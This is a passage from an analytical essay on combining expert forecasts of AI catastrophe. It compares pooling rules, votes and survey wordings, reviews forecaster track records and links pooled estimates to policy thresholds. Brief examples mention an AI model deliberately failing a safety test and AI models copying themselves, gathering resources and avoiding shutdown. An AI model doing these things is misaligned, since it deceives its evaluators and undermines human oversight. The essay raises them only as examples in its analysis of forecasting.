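The choice of rule matters less when the forecasts come from repeated runs of one AI system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten runs and got a Brier score of 0.114 with the median. The mean did about as well, whether or not the highest and lowest forecasts were dropped, and all three methods did far better than a single run. The rules differ more when a run fails. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calculates that one failed run in five lowers a forecast of 95% by about nine percentage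 points if the probabilities are averaged, but only about four if the log-odds are averaged.

A rule seems to be more accurate when its bias happens to offset the forecasters' bias. Extremizing helped when forecasters were underconfident, taking the mean helped when they were overconfident, and a rule that lowers every estimate helped when they said yes too often. Choosing a rule for AI catastrophe on this basis would require knowing which way the experts are biased.

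### Votes against averaged confidence

Votes are harder to score because a majority gives a verdict rather than a probability. On a yes-or-no question about whether something will happen, the majority votes yes exactly when the median credence is above 50%. So a vote and a pooled probability give different verdicts only if the median and the pooled probability are on opposite sides of 50%.

Counting right and wrong verdicts reveals little about which rule is more accurate, because different rules can give the same verdict. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of reports of 30% and 80%. The mean is 55%, the geometric pool 57% and the multiplicative pool (starting from even odds) 63%. All three are above 50%, so they all count as a yes and are right or wrong together.

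Comparing votes with averages is more informative when people also state how confident they are. Suppose three people give probabilities of 55%, 55% and 5%. The vote is 2 to 1 for yes, but the mean is 38%. The mean is a better guide than the vote if the third person is confident because they know something, and a worse one if they are usually confident regardless of what they know.

*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested several ways of combining crowd workers' answers. Majority voting did worst, matching the other methods only on the easiest questions. A Bayesian rule that used the workers' confidence was the most accurate on average, at a slightly higher cost. However, the test assumed that workers were independent, which favours elaborate rules, and it didn't use real-world data. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) says earlier research found a simple majority surprisingly hard to beat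 consistently, even with weights. According to *Can simple transmission chains foster collective intelligence in binary-choice tasks?* (2017), the trouble with weighting by confidence is that confidence is often, but not always, a good sign of accuracy.

Letting people talk before they vote isn't a reliable remedy either. *The Crowd Classification Problem* reports that there is no known way to predict whether discussion will make a group's vote more or less accurate.

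### Asking people to predict the vote

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) recounts that when real crowds are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes (the capital is Harrisburg). Adding voters won't correct the error, and neither will weighting votes by confidence if the people who say yes are sure of themselves.

The surprisingly popular method, which Prelec and colleagues tried on art prices, asks each person for their answer and for the share of people they expect to say yes. It then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. On average, they expect 70% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 85%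 to say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 85%, or about 75%. Only 65% said yes, so the method picks "no".

To see why this works, suppose a share *a* of a large group will vote yes if the true answer is yes, and a smaller share *b* will if it is no. Everyone knows both shares, but not the answer. A person whose credence in yes is c will predict

c × a + (1 − c) × b

This prediction is between b and a for anyone who isn't certain of the answer, and so is the average prediction. The real share is therefore above the average prediction if the answer is yes, when it equals a, and below it if the answer is no, when it equals b. This holds whether or not a is more than 50%.

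The method could be useful for judging AI systems. Suppose 30% of reviewers would notice that a model had deliberately failed a safety test, and 10% would wrongly suspect a model that hadn't. If the reviewers predict 15% yes votes on average and 28% vote yes, the method's answer is that the model failed deliberately, even though 72% voted no.

This depends on reviewers having seen enough past cases to know roughly how such votes go, and nobody has seen any of AI catastrophe. The method also can't help when experts unanimously vote that a catastrophe won't happen, and even when it works, it gives a verdict rather than a probability.

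### Rare events hardly affect the scores

Most questions in forecasting tests have middling probabilities, for which the rules give similar results. Sevilla simulated 100,000 panels of ten people. When the individual probabilities were mostly between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric pool typically differed by at most three percentage points. When they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference could reach 18 points.

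Simon M's calculations used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so they can't show how accurate each rule is when one person says 1% and another says 0.001%. Some experts disagree by that much about AI catastrophe.

The Brier score makes the problem worse. Take two pairs of forecasters, and suppose neither event happens:

| Forecasts | Mean | Geometric pool | Brier score, mean | Brier score, geometric pool |
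|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 45% | 44.5% | 0.2025 | 0.1980 |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.04% | 0.0026 | 0.0001 |

In the first pair, the rules' estimates differ by half a percentage point and their scores by 0.0045. In the second pair, one rule gives a risk nearly five times as high as the other, yet their scores differ by only 0.0024. So a rule could have the best average score on hundreds of ordinary questions and still be badly wrong about rare dangers.

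Even a flat "no", meaning a forecast of zero, scores well on rare events. If an event has probability q, forecasting zero instead of q worsens the expected Brier score by only q², which is 0.16 when q is 40%, 0.01 when it is 10%, and 0.0001 when it is 1%. The logarithmic score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty, but only if the event happens.

Researchers could find out which rule is more accurate at low probabilities if they had hundreds of comparable rare events, but for AI catastrophe they don't. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). So the individual forecasts may be inaccurate before anyone combines them.

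### How forecasters have done on AI so far

The other available evidence is how well the same sorts of people have predicted AI progress. The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

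| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying each column shows how strongly the outcomes favour the experts. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent. They weren't, because AI improving faster than expected could make a forecaster miss all four. If they amount to one question, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

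Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were much too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so, which suggests that neither was simply pessimistic about technology. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, a large gain. But only weak evidence showed that the median beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, and it didn't beat one that extended the current trend.

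*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The AI experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

It has happened again since. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Todd, a writer on AI who is also a LEAP panelist, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but were also too slow, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Some of the misses are enormous:

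- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It reached 94% by September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
- In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

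This isn't a controlled comparison, because Todd chose which forecasts to review and some of Todd's own were rough statements from an article. Forecasters also got some things right, including the absence so far of large effects on GDP and employment. Still, misses this large would be hard to hide by choosing different forecasts. Todd's early forecasts were too low largely because progress had sped up in 2024 and it wasn't clear whether that would last, so Todd often guessed somewhere between the slower and faster rates. If other forecasters did the same, many of their misses also come from that one mistake.

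### Why pooling doesn't remove a shared bias

No ordinary pooling rule could have made the Olympiad forecast accurate. The two groups' figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Their mean is 5.45%, their geometric pool is 4.5%, and any rule that stays between the two figures gives at most 8.6%. Extremizing the geometric pool with the power of 2.5 from the Metaculus test would have lowered it to 0.05%.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways that combining forecasts can improve accuracy: reducing bias, reducing noise and using more information. Pooling and voting both cancel noise (people's separate errors) but not a bias that everyone shares.

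Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. A third of the panel gets the odds right, a third makes them three times too high, and a third makes them three times too low. Now add a shared bias that divides everyone's odds by five, or multiplies them by five:

| | No shared bias | Everyone's odds 5 times too low | Everyone's odds 5 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
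| Individual credences | 3.6%, 10%, 25% | 0.7%, 2.2%, 6.3% | 15.6%, 35.7%, 62.5% |
| Median | 10% | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Geometric pool | 10% | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Mean | 12.9% | 3.1% | 37.9% |
| Vote on "at least 5%" | passes, 2 to 1 | fails, 1 to 2 | passes, 3 to 0 |

The results are the same for any panel size. With no shared bias, the members' separate errors cancel exactly in the median and the geometric pool, and nearly cancel in the mean. The shared bias, a factor of five, doesn't cancel under any rule. The mean always gives a higher result than the other two rules on a panel like this, which puts it slightly closer to 10% in the middle column but makes it the least accurate in the last. Someone looking at the biased panels couldn't detect the bias, because their members disagree by the same factors as those of the unbiased panel.

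### From AI progress to AI catastrophe

If experts have underestimated AI progress, they may also have underestimated the risk of catastrophe by dates in the near future, though this does not necessarily follow. Suppose someone thinks very capable AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe by then if it did, for a combined risk of 3%. If its arrival now looks 90% likely, the same person should raise the combined risk to 9%. But they might also change the 10%, in either direction, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work, while progress without disaster is some evidence that the systems are easier to control than they feared.

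For risk by 2100, the speed of progress matters much less. In another of the institute's projects, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent about 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the risk of extinction at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Yet they agreed almost exactly about capabilities, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group 88%. Learning that AI will reach that level sooner than either group thought doesn't settle what happens afterwards.

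The project also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best of them could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a yes very unlikely.

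In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. This could mean that forecasting the short run and judging existential risk take different skills, or that 38 questions are too few to identify the skilled people, especially when the most and least accurate groups differed so little in accuracy.

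Either way, these track records are of little use to an analyst. On Metaculus, choosing better weights mattered more than choosing a better rule. But if accurate and inaccurate forecasters have similar views about catastrophe, giving the accurate ones more weight will hardly change the pooled estimate. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good short-term proxies are hard to find.

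More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1 on when such AI arrives, but it would not show whether people can control it.

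## What recent surveys say under different rules

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, in the ninth round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts gave separate estimates for two futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

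| If AI progress by 2030 is | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' overall estimate would also depend on how likely they think each future is, so neither row gives it. But suppose every expert thinks the risk is lowest if progress is slow and highest if it's rapid. Each expert's overall estimate is then between their own two numbers. Raising everyone's number can't lower the median, so the median overall estimate for 2100 must be between 2% and 10%.

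In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half ran from 14% to 50%. These figures imply a geometric pool of between roughly 27% and 35%. The three rules give similar results here because nobody gave a very small probability.

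The 2022 existential-risk tournament provides an older set of estimates for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

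The other set comes from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. That survey largely repeated AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In both years, researchers had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one.

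The table shows how each group would vote on whether the risk is at least 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%. A dash means that the published medians aren't enough to determine the figure.

| Group and event | Mean | Median | Geometric pool | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, over 10% of people killed by 2100, slow progress | – | 2% | – | yes | no | no | no |
| The same, rapid progress | – | 10% | – | yes | yes | yes or tie | no |
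| Summit attendees, extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 34% | 25% | 27% to 35% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tournament AI experts, extinction from AI by 2100 | – | 3% | – | yes | no | no | no |
| Tournament superforecasters, the same | – | 0.38% | – | no | no | no | no |
| AI researchers in 2022, extremely bad outcome | 14% | 5% | 0% | yes | yes | no (48%) | no |
| AI researchers in 2023, the same | 9% | 5% | – | yes | yes (58%) | no (38%) | no |

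For LEAP's rapid scenario, the result of a vote depends on whether the threshold is "at least 10%" or "more than 10%". The median is exactly 10%, so at least half of the experts said 10% or more, and a vote on "at least 10%" would pass or tie. At least half also said 10% or less, so a vote on "more than 10%" would fail or tie.

### Zero, 5% or 14% from the same answers

The 2022 survey of AI researchers shows most clearly how much the rule matters. A quarter of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%, which makes the geometric pool zero, even though 48% of all the researchers gave it at least 10%. If the other three quarters had a geometric pool of 10%, replacing each zero with 0.1% would make the whole group's pool 3.3%, while replacing each with 0.0001% would make it 0.6%. Many of the zeros probably mean "less than 1%", because people dividing 100% among five outcomes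 tend to use whole numbers.

The tournament has the same problem. Seven participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Even among the rest, the lowest 5% of answers were about one in a million or less, while the highest 5% were 37% or more.

The rule can also determine whether the researchers seem to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, their mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

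The median is less stable than this makes it look. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at one round number for years and then jump to the next. In 2022, the median of 559 researchers' answers would have doubled if about a dozen of them had said 10% instead of 5%.

### How the wording changes the answer

In the same LEAP round, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For the catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the medians for 2050 were 1% and 5%. A newspaper could accurately report either that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050 or that they think a catastrophe by then is very unlikely. Superforecasters, who gave such low estimates of extinction in 2022, put the smaller event at 70%, higher than the experts did.

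These are obviously different events, so the answers should differ. Smaller changes in wording matter too. In 2023, AI Impacts also gave each researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Question | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause it? | 47% |
| Will human inability to control future advanced AI systems cause it? | 51% |
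| Will future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 41% |

A vote on whether the risk is at least 10% would pass with the second wording and fail with the other two. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. The four-point difference between them could be chance, since different people answered each question. The ten-point difference between the second and third is too large to be chance, but the deadline in the third wording gives people a good reason to lower their estimates.

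The mean was 16.2% with the first of these wordings, but the five-outcome question gave a mean of only 9% for an extremely bad outcome. This is strange because the five-outcome question asks people to suppose that very capable AI will exist. Extinction from AI is hard to imagine without such AI, so the supposition should make their answers higher. Perhaps people give extinction a lower probability when they also have to give probabilities for four other outcomes.

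Wording affects predictions about AI progress at least as much. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Half the researchers estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which AI would have a given probability of reaching it. For the question about tasks, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17.

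Even when a survey defines the event carefully, people interpret the definition differently. At the summit, one respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. So the median of 25% combines answers to slightly different questions.

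### Do the questions promote a view?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that simply asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objects to questions that require people to assume machines will surpass humans at everything, which some researchers doubt. He thinks most respondents don't analyse the risk carefully before they answer.

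Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complains that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction or what the AI would be capable of.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace also argues that people underestimate how robust the methods are because of misunderstandings. The first reply is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't show that the wording avoids biasing the answers.

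The survey's results count against Dietterich's second objection. Researchers gave lower probabilities on the question that required them to assume machines would surpass humans than on the extinction questions, which did not require this assumption. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the numbers.

His first objection, that the form of a question can greatly change the answers, is harder to dismiss. In the public survey, the median risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected this to matter less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller for superforecasters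 than for the public could change their estimates enormously. It's also unclear whether the odds caused the effect or the examples of rare events that came with them.

In some surveys, people put much more work into analyzing the questions. Tournament participants spent months on them, and LEAP forecasters write explanations of their answers. The AI experts' median in the tournament was 3%, and the medians in LEAP are 2% and 10%, so extra effort hasn't made experts' estimates negligible. But the tournament's superforecasters worked on the same questions, and their median was 0.38%.

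### Who answers

The tournament allows the cleanest comparison between groups, because everyone estimated the probability of the same event at the same time. The median for extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. The specialists' median is more than twelve times the superforecasters', and neither the aggregation rule nor the wording can explain the difference, because both were the same for every group.

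The difference may not be due to expertise. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and takes existential risk very seriously, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of AI.

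Who takes part matters just as much in a larger survey. About 14% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied, and 38% of those who replied gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could range from about 5%, if none of the others would have given that answer, to about 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but a larger sample doesn't narrow this range unless a larger proportion of people reply.

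Grace and colleagues checked for response bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that senior researchers gave much the same estimates as junior ones. The invitations were also vague about the topic, so people were less likely to take part because they were worried about extinction. This is reassuring, but worried and unworried people of the same age and background could still have replied at different rates. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also pointed out that AI Impacts still hadn't sampled the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors often think other risks are more urgent.

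Selection is strongest at the summit, where people attend because they already work on existential risk. One reader objected that the organisers had also chosen people who share a particular set of ideas, circulated essays promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes decided which essays were most prominent, and that many people probably answered the poll before reading them. The median of 25% is good evidence about what this community believes but much weaker evidence about the risk itself, since people who thought the risk was 0.1% would mostly have chosen other careers.

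The figures that individuals give to journalists are even more selected, because a researcher who thinks the risk is 1% is less likely to make the news. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two high figures that no rule could sensibly combine. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the cited statement gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

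### Surveys that count heads

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided probabilities. Their team at University College London collected 4,260 responses from AI researchers in June and July 2024. Researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Asked about AI overall, 87% said its benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

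Many researchers could be among both the 87% in the London survey and the 38% in the AI Impacts survey who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, even though the two results look very different. For example, a researcher might put the risk of extinction at 10%, think AI will probably do enormous good, and worry most about criminals using it next year. This person would be in both groups, and their one worry in the London survey would be "malicious use".

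The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted answers into about 50 categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Merging the three would give up to 8.4%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one of them, which could put the merged category ahead of jobs.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction reveals very little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are. That seems wrong about the answers themselves, since in 2022 a quarter were 0% and nearly half were 10% or more. It's a fairer criticism of headlines that report only the median. O'Donovan and colleagues also present the 3% as a corrective to the focus on long-term risks in AI safety. It does show that few researchers would put existential risk first, but it doesn't show that anyone's probability is wrong.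 Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account of the study, says the answers are valuable for what they reveal about how researchers currently see the risks, not as predictions.

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey can look calm or alarmed, depending on which of their answers are reported. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

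When the organisers asked which problems should get more or fewer resources, even the summit's attendees leaned slightly, on average, towards *fewer* for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about changing the current allocation, so the answers don't show how large they think the risk is. Someone who thinks the danger is enormous can still answer "fewer" if they think other dangers are more neglected. In the same survey, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

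Vague thresholds also make survey answers hard to interpret. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed it is "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could reasonably agree or disagree.

The public can seem more worried than experts when a survey counts votes, but less worried when it asks for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 9% of the researchers they surveyed said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. But in LEAP, the general public gave a 35% probability to an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. The surveys covered different people in different years, so the comparison is loose. Both results could still be true, since experts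 may expect more accidents and also greater benefits.

Some recent head counts are about policy. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster. Researchers may well have changed their minds since, but the two results don't establish that, because the questions and samples differ.

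"Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies that people often treat very differently. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. If 45% of a group wanted to slow down and 10% wanted to stop, 55% would favour "slowing or stopping", although neither policy alone would have a majority.

The CBS poll also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Other polls that autumn found similar concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in the Quinnipiac University Poll that found 73% concerned about human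 survival, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. The London researchers also put human misuse first.

A majority for slowing down, like the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, doesn't show how large people think the risk is. To connect a probability with a policy, pollsters would also have to ask how much risk people would accept, as the Institute for Security and Technology did in a survey of national security specialists.

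## From a pooled estimate to a policy choice

A probability of catastrophe can't justify a policy by itself, because it also matters how much the policy costs and how much of the risk it removes. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the policy, L the loss if one happens, C the cost of the policy, and r the fraction of the risk that the policy removes. (C and L must be in the same units, such as money or lives.) The expected loss is pL without the policy and C + (1 − r)pL with it, so the policy is worth its cost when

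C + (1 − r)pL < pL, which means p > C / (rL)

The probability C / (rL) is the policy's action threshold. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI developers would cost 1, a catastrophe would cost 100, and licensing would remove 20% of the risk. The threshold is then 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%. The panel of five from the first section has a mean credence of 17.4%, a median of 6% and a geometric pool of 4.5%, so licensing is worth its cost if we use the mean or the median, but not if we use the geometric pool.

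Other policies have other thresholds, even if everyone agrees about the danger:

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Action threshold | Mean, 17.4% | Median, 6% | Geometric pool, 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% | worth it | worth it | worth it |
| Licensing | 1 | 20% | 5% | worth it | worth it | not worth it |
| A long pause | 8 | 50% | 16% | worth it | not worth it | not worth it |

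If each member votes for a policy when their own credence exceeds its threshold, safety tests pass 4 to 1, licensing passes 3 to 2, and the pause fails 2 to 3. A majority vote on a threshold always gives the same result as comparing the median credence with that threshold. The panel therefore rejects the pause, even though the mean credence is high enough to justify it.

People can also disagree about L. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might put it at 10,000 instead of 100. The threshold for licensing would then be 0.05%, and even the panel member whose estimate is 0.1% would support it.

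### How much would the policy help?

The decision depends only on the product of r and p, so overestimating either one by a factor of two has the same effect. If licensing removed 5% of the risk instead of 20%, its threshold would be 20%, above all three pooled estimates. If it removed 30%, the threshold would be 3.3%, below all three. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI are likely to increase the risk of extinction. An increase would make r negative, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify the policy.

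Most surveys ask only about p. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also considered a scenario in which people adopt "pragmatic mitigations". Even then, they gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes, and five of those risks more than 10%. The remaining risk alone doesn't show how much the mitigations help. If 12% remains, r is 8% for an initial risk of 13% and 76% for an initial risk of 50%.

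The value of acting now also depends on what governments would do later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters expect warning events to lead to protective mandates before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity, while others are less sure. Suppose the risk is 10% if nobody ever introduces licensing and 8% if a government introduces it today. That reduction is worth 2, twice the cost. But if a government that waited would introduce licensing after a warning, and this would prevent half of the same catastrophes, the risk from waiting would be 9%. Licensing today would then be worth only 1 and would just break even. (It would do slightly better if we counted the cost of introducing it later.)

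Pooling p and r separately can make a panel support a policy that all its members oppose. Suppose an engineer thinks the risk is high but licensing would barely reduce it, and a lawyer thinks the risk is low but licensing would reduce it a lot:

| | Risk without licensing | Share removed | Risk with licensing | Expected gain, before the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 18% | 5% | 17.1% | 0.9 |
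| Lawyer | 2% | 40% | 1.2% | 0.8 |
| Averaging the first two columns | 10% | 22.5% | 7.75% | 2.25 |
| Averaging the risks with and without licensing | 10% | 8.5% | 9.15% | 0.85 |

The engineer and the lawyer both think licensing costs more than it gains. Averaging p and r separately gives a gain of 2.25, because it combines the engineer's worry about AI with the lawyer's confidence in licensing. This is the same problem that arises when pooling step by step. The organisers can avoid it by asking each person for the risk with the policy and the risk without it, and averaging those.

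Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which a group loses money by mixing two methods of combining probabilities. Bill and Sue disagree about a biased coin and about the weather, but both think the two are independent. Averaging their probabilities for a combination such as "heads and rain" gives a different result from multiplying their average for heads by their average for rain. If they accept bets at prices from both methods, a bookmaker can win $52.50 from them whatever happens. They could avoid this loss by using only the averages for the combinations.

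### The case for the mean when everyone shares the same values

If the members agree on C, r and L, the best argument for using their mean credence is that it gives the same answer as averaging their expected gains. With licensing, the five members expect net gains of −0.98, −0.8, 0.2, 3 and 11. These average 2.48, which is also the expected gain at their mean credence (0.2 × 17.4% × 100 − 1). The two figures always match because each extra percentage point of risk adds the same amount to the expected gain.

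This alone isn't a strong reason to use the mean, because someone who doubts that the member at 60% deserves as much weight as the others will also doubt that a group should average its members' expected gains.

Elkin and Pettigrew report a stronger result, which follows from the economist Philippe Mongin's 1995 work. Suppose the members have the same values and there are at least three possible outcomes. If a pooling rule can give something other than a weighted average of the members' probabilities, then in some cases everyone prefers one option but the group's probabilities favour another.

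The two experts from the section on averaging show how this can happen. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but they disagree about whether misuse or loss of control is the more likely cause, so geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives only 6.25%. Suppose a policy would remove 20% of both risks at a cost of 1.6, so its threshold is 8%. Both experts would support the policy, but the pooled estimate is too low to justify it.

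The general proof uses the same idea. Every weighted average of these two experts' opinions also puts the total risk at 10%. For any pool that isn't a weighted average, we can always construct a pair of options for which its difference from every weighted average matters. The weights don't have to be equal, so the theorem doesn't support giving an unreliable judge as much weight as an expert. If the only question is whether a catastrophe will happen, any pool between the lowest and highest credence respects unanimous preferences about a policy, so geometric pooling and the median do too.

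Respecting unanimity isn't always desirable. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 1%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls in total (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 1%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball will say 99%. So if both say 1%, both drew white balls and the total is certainly even. Their average is 1%, but the observer should accept a bet on "even" that both of them would refuse.

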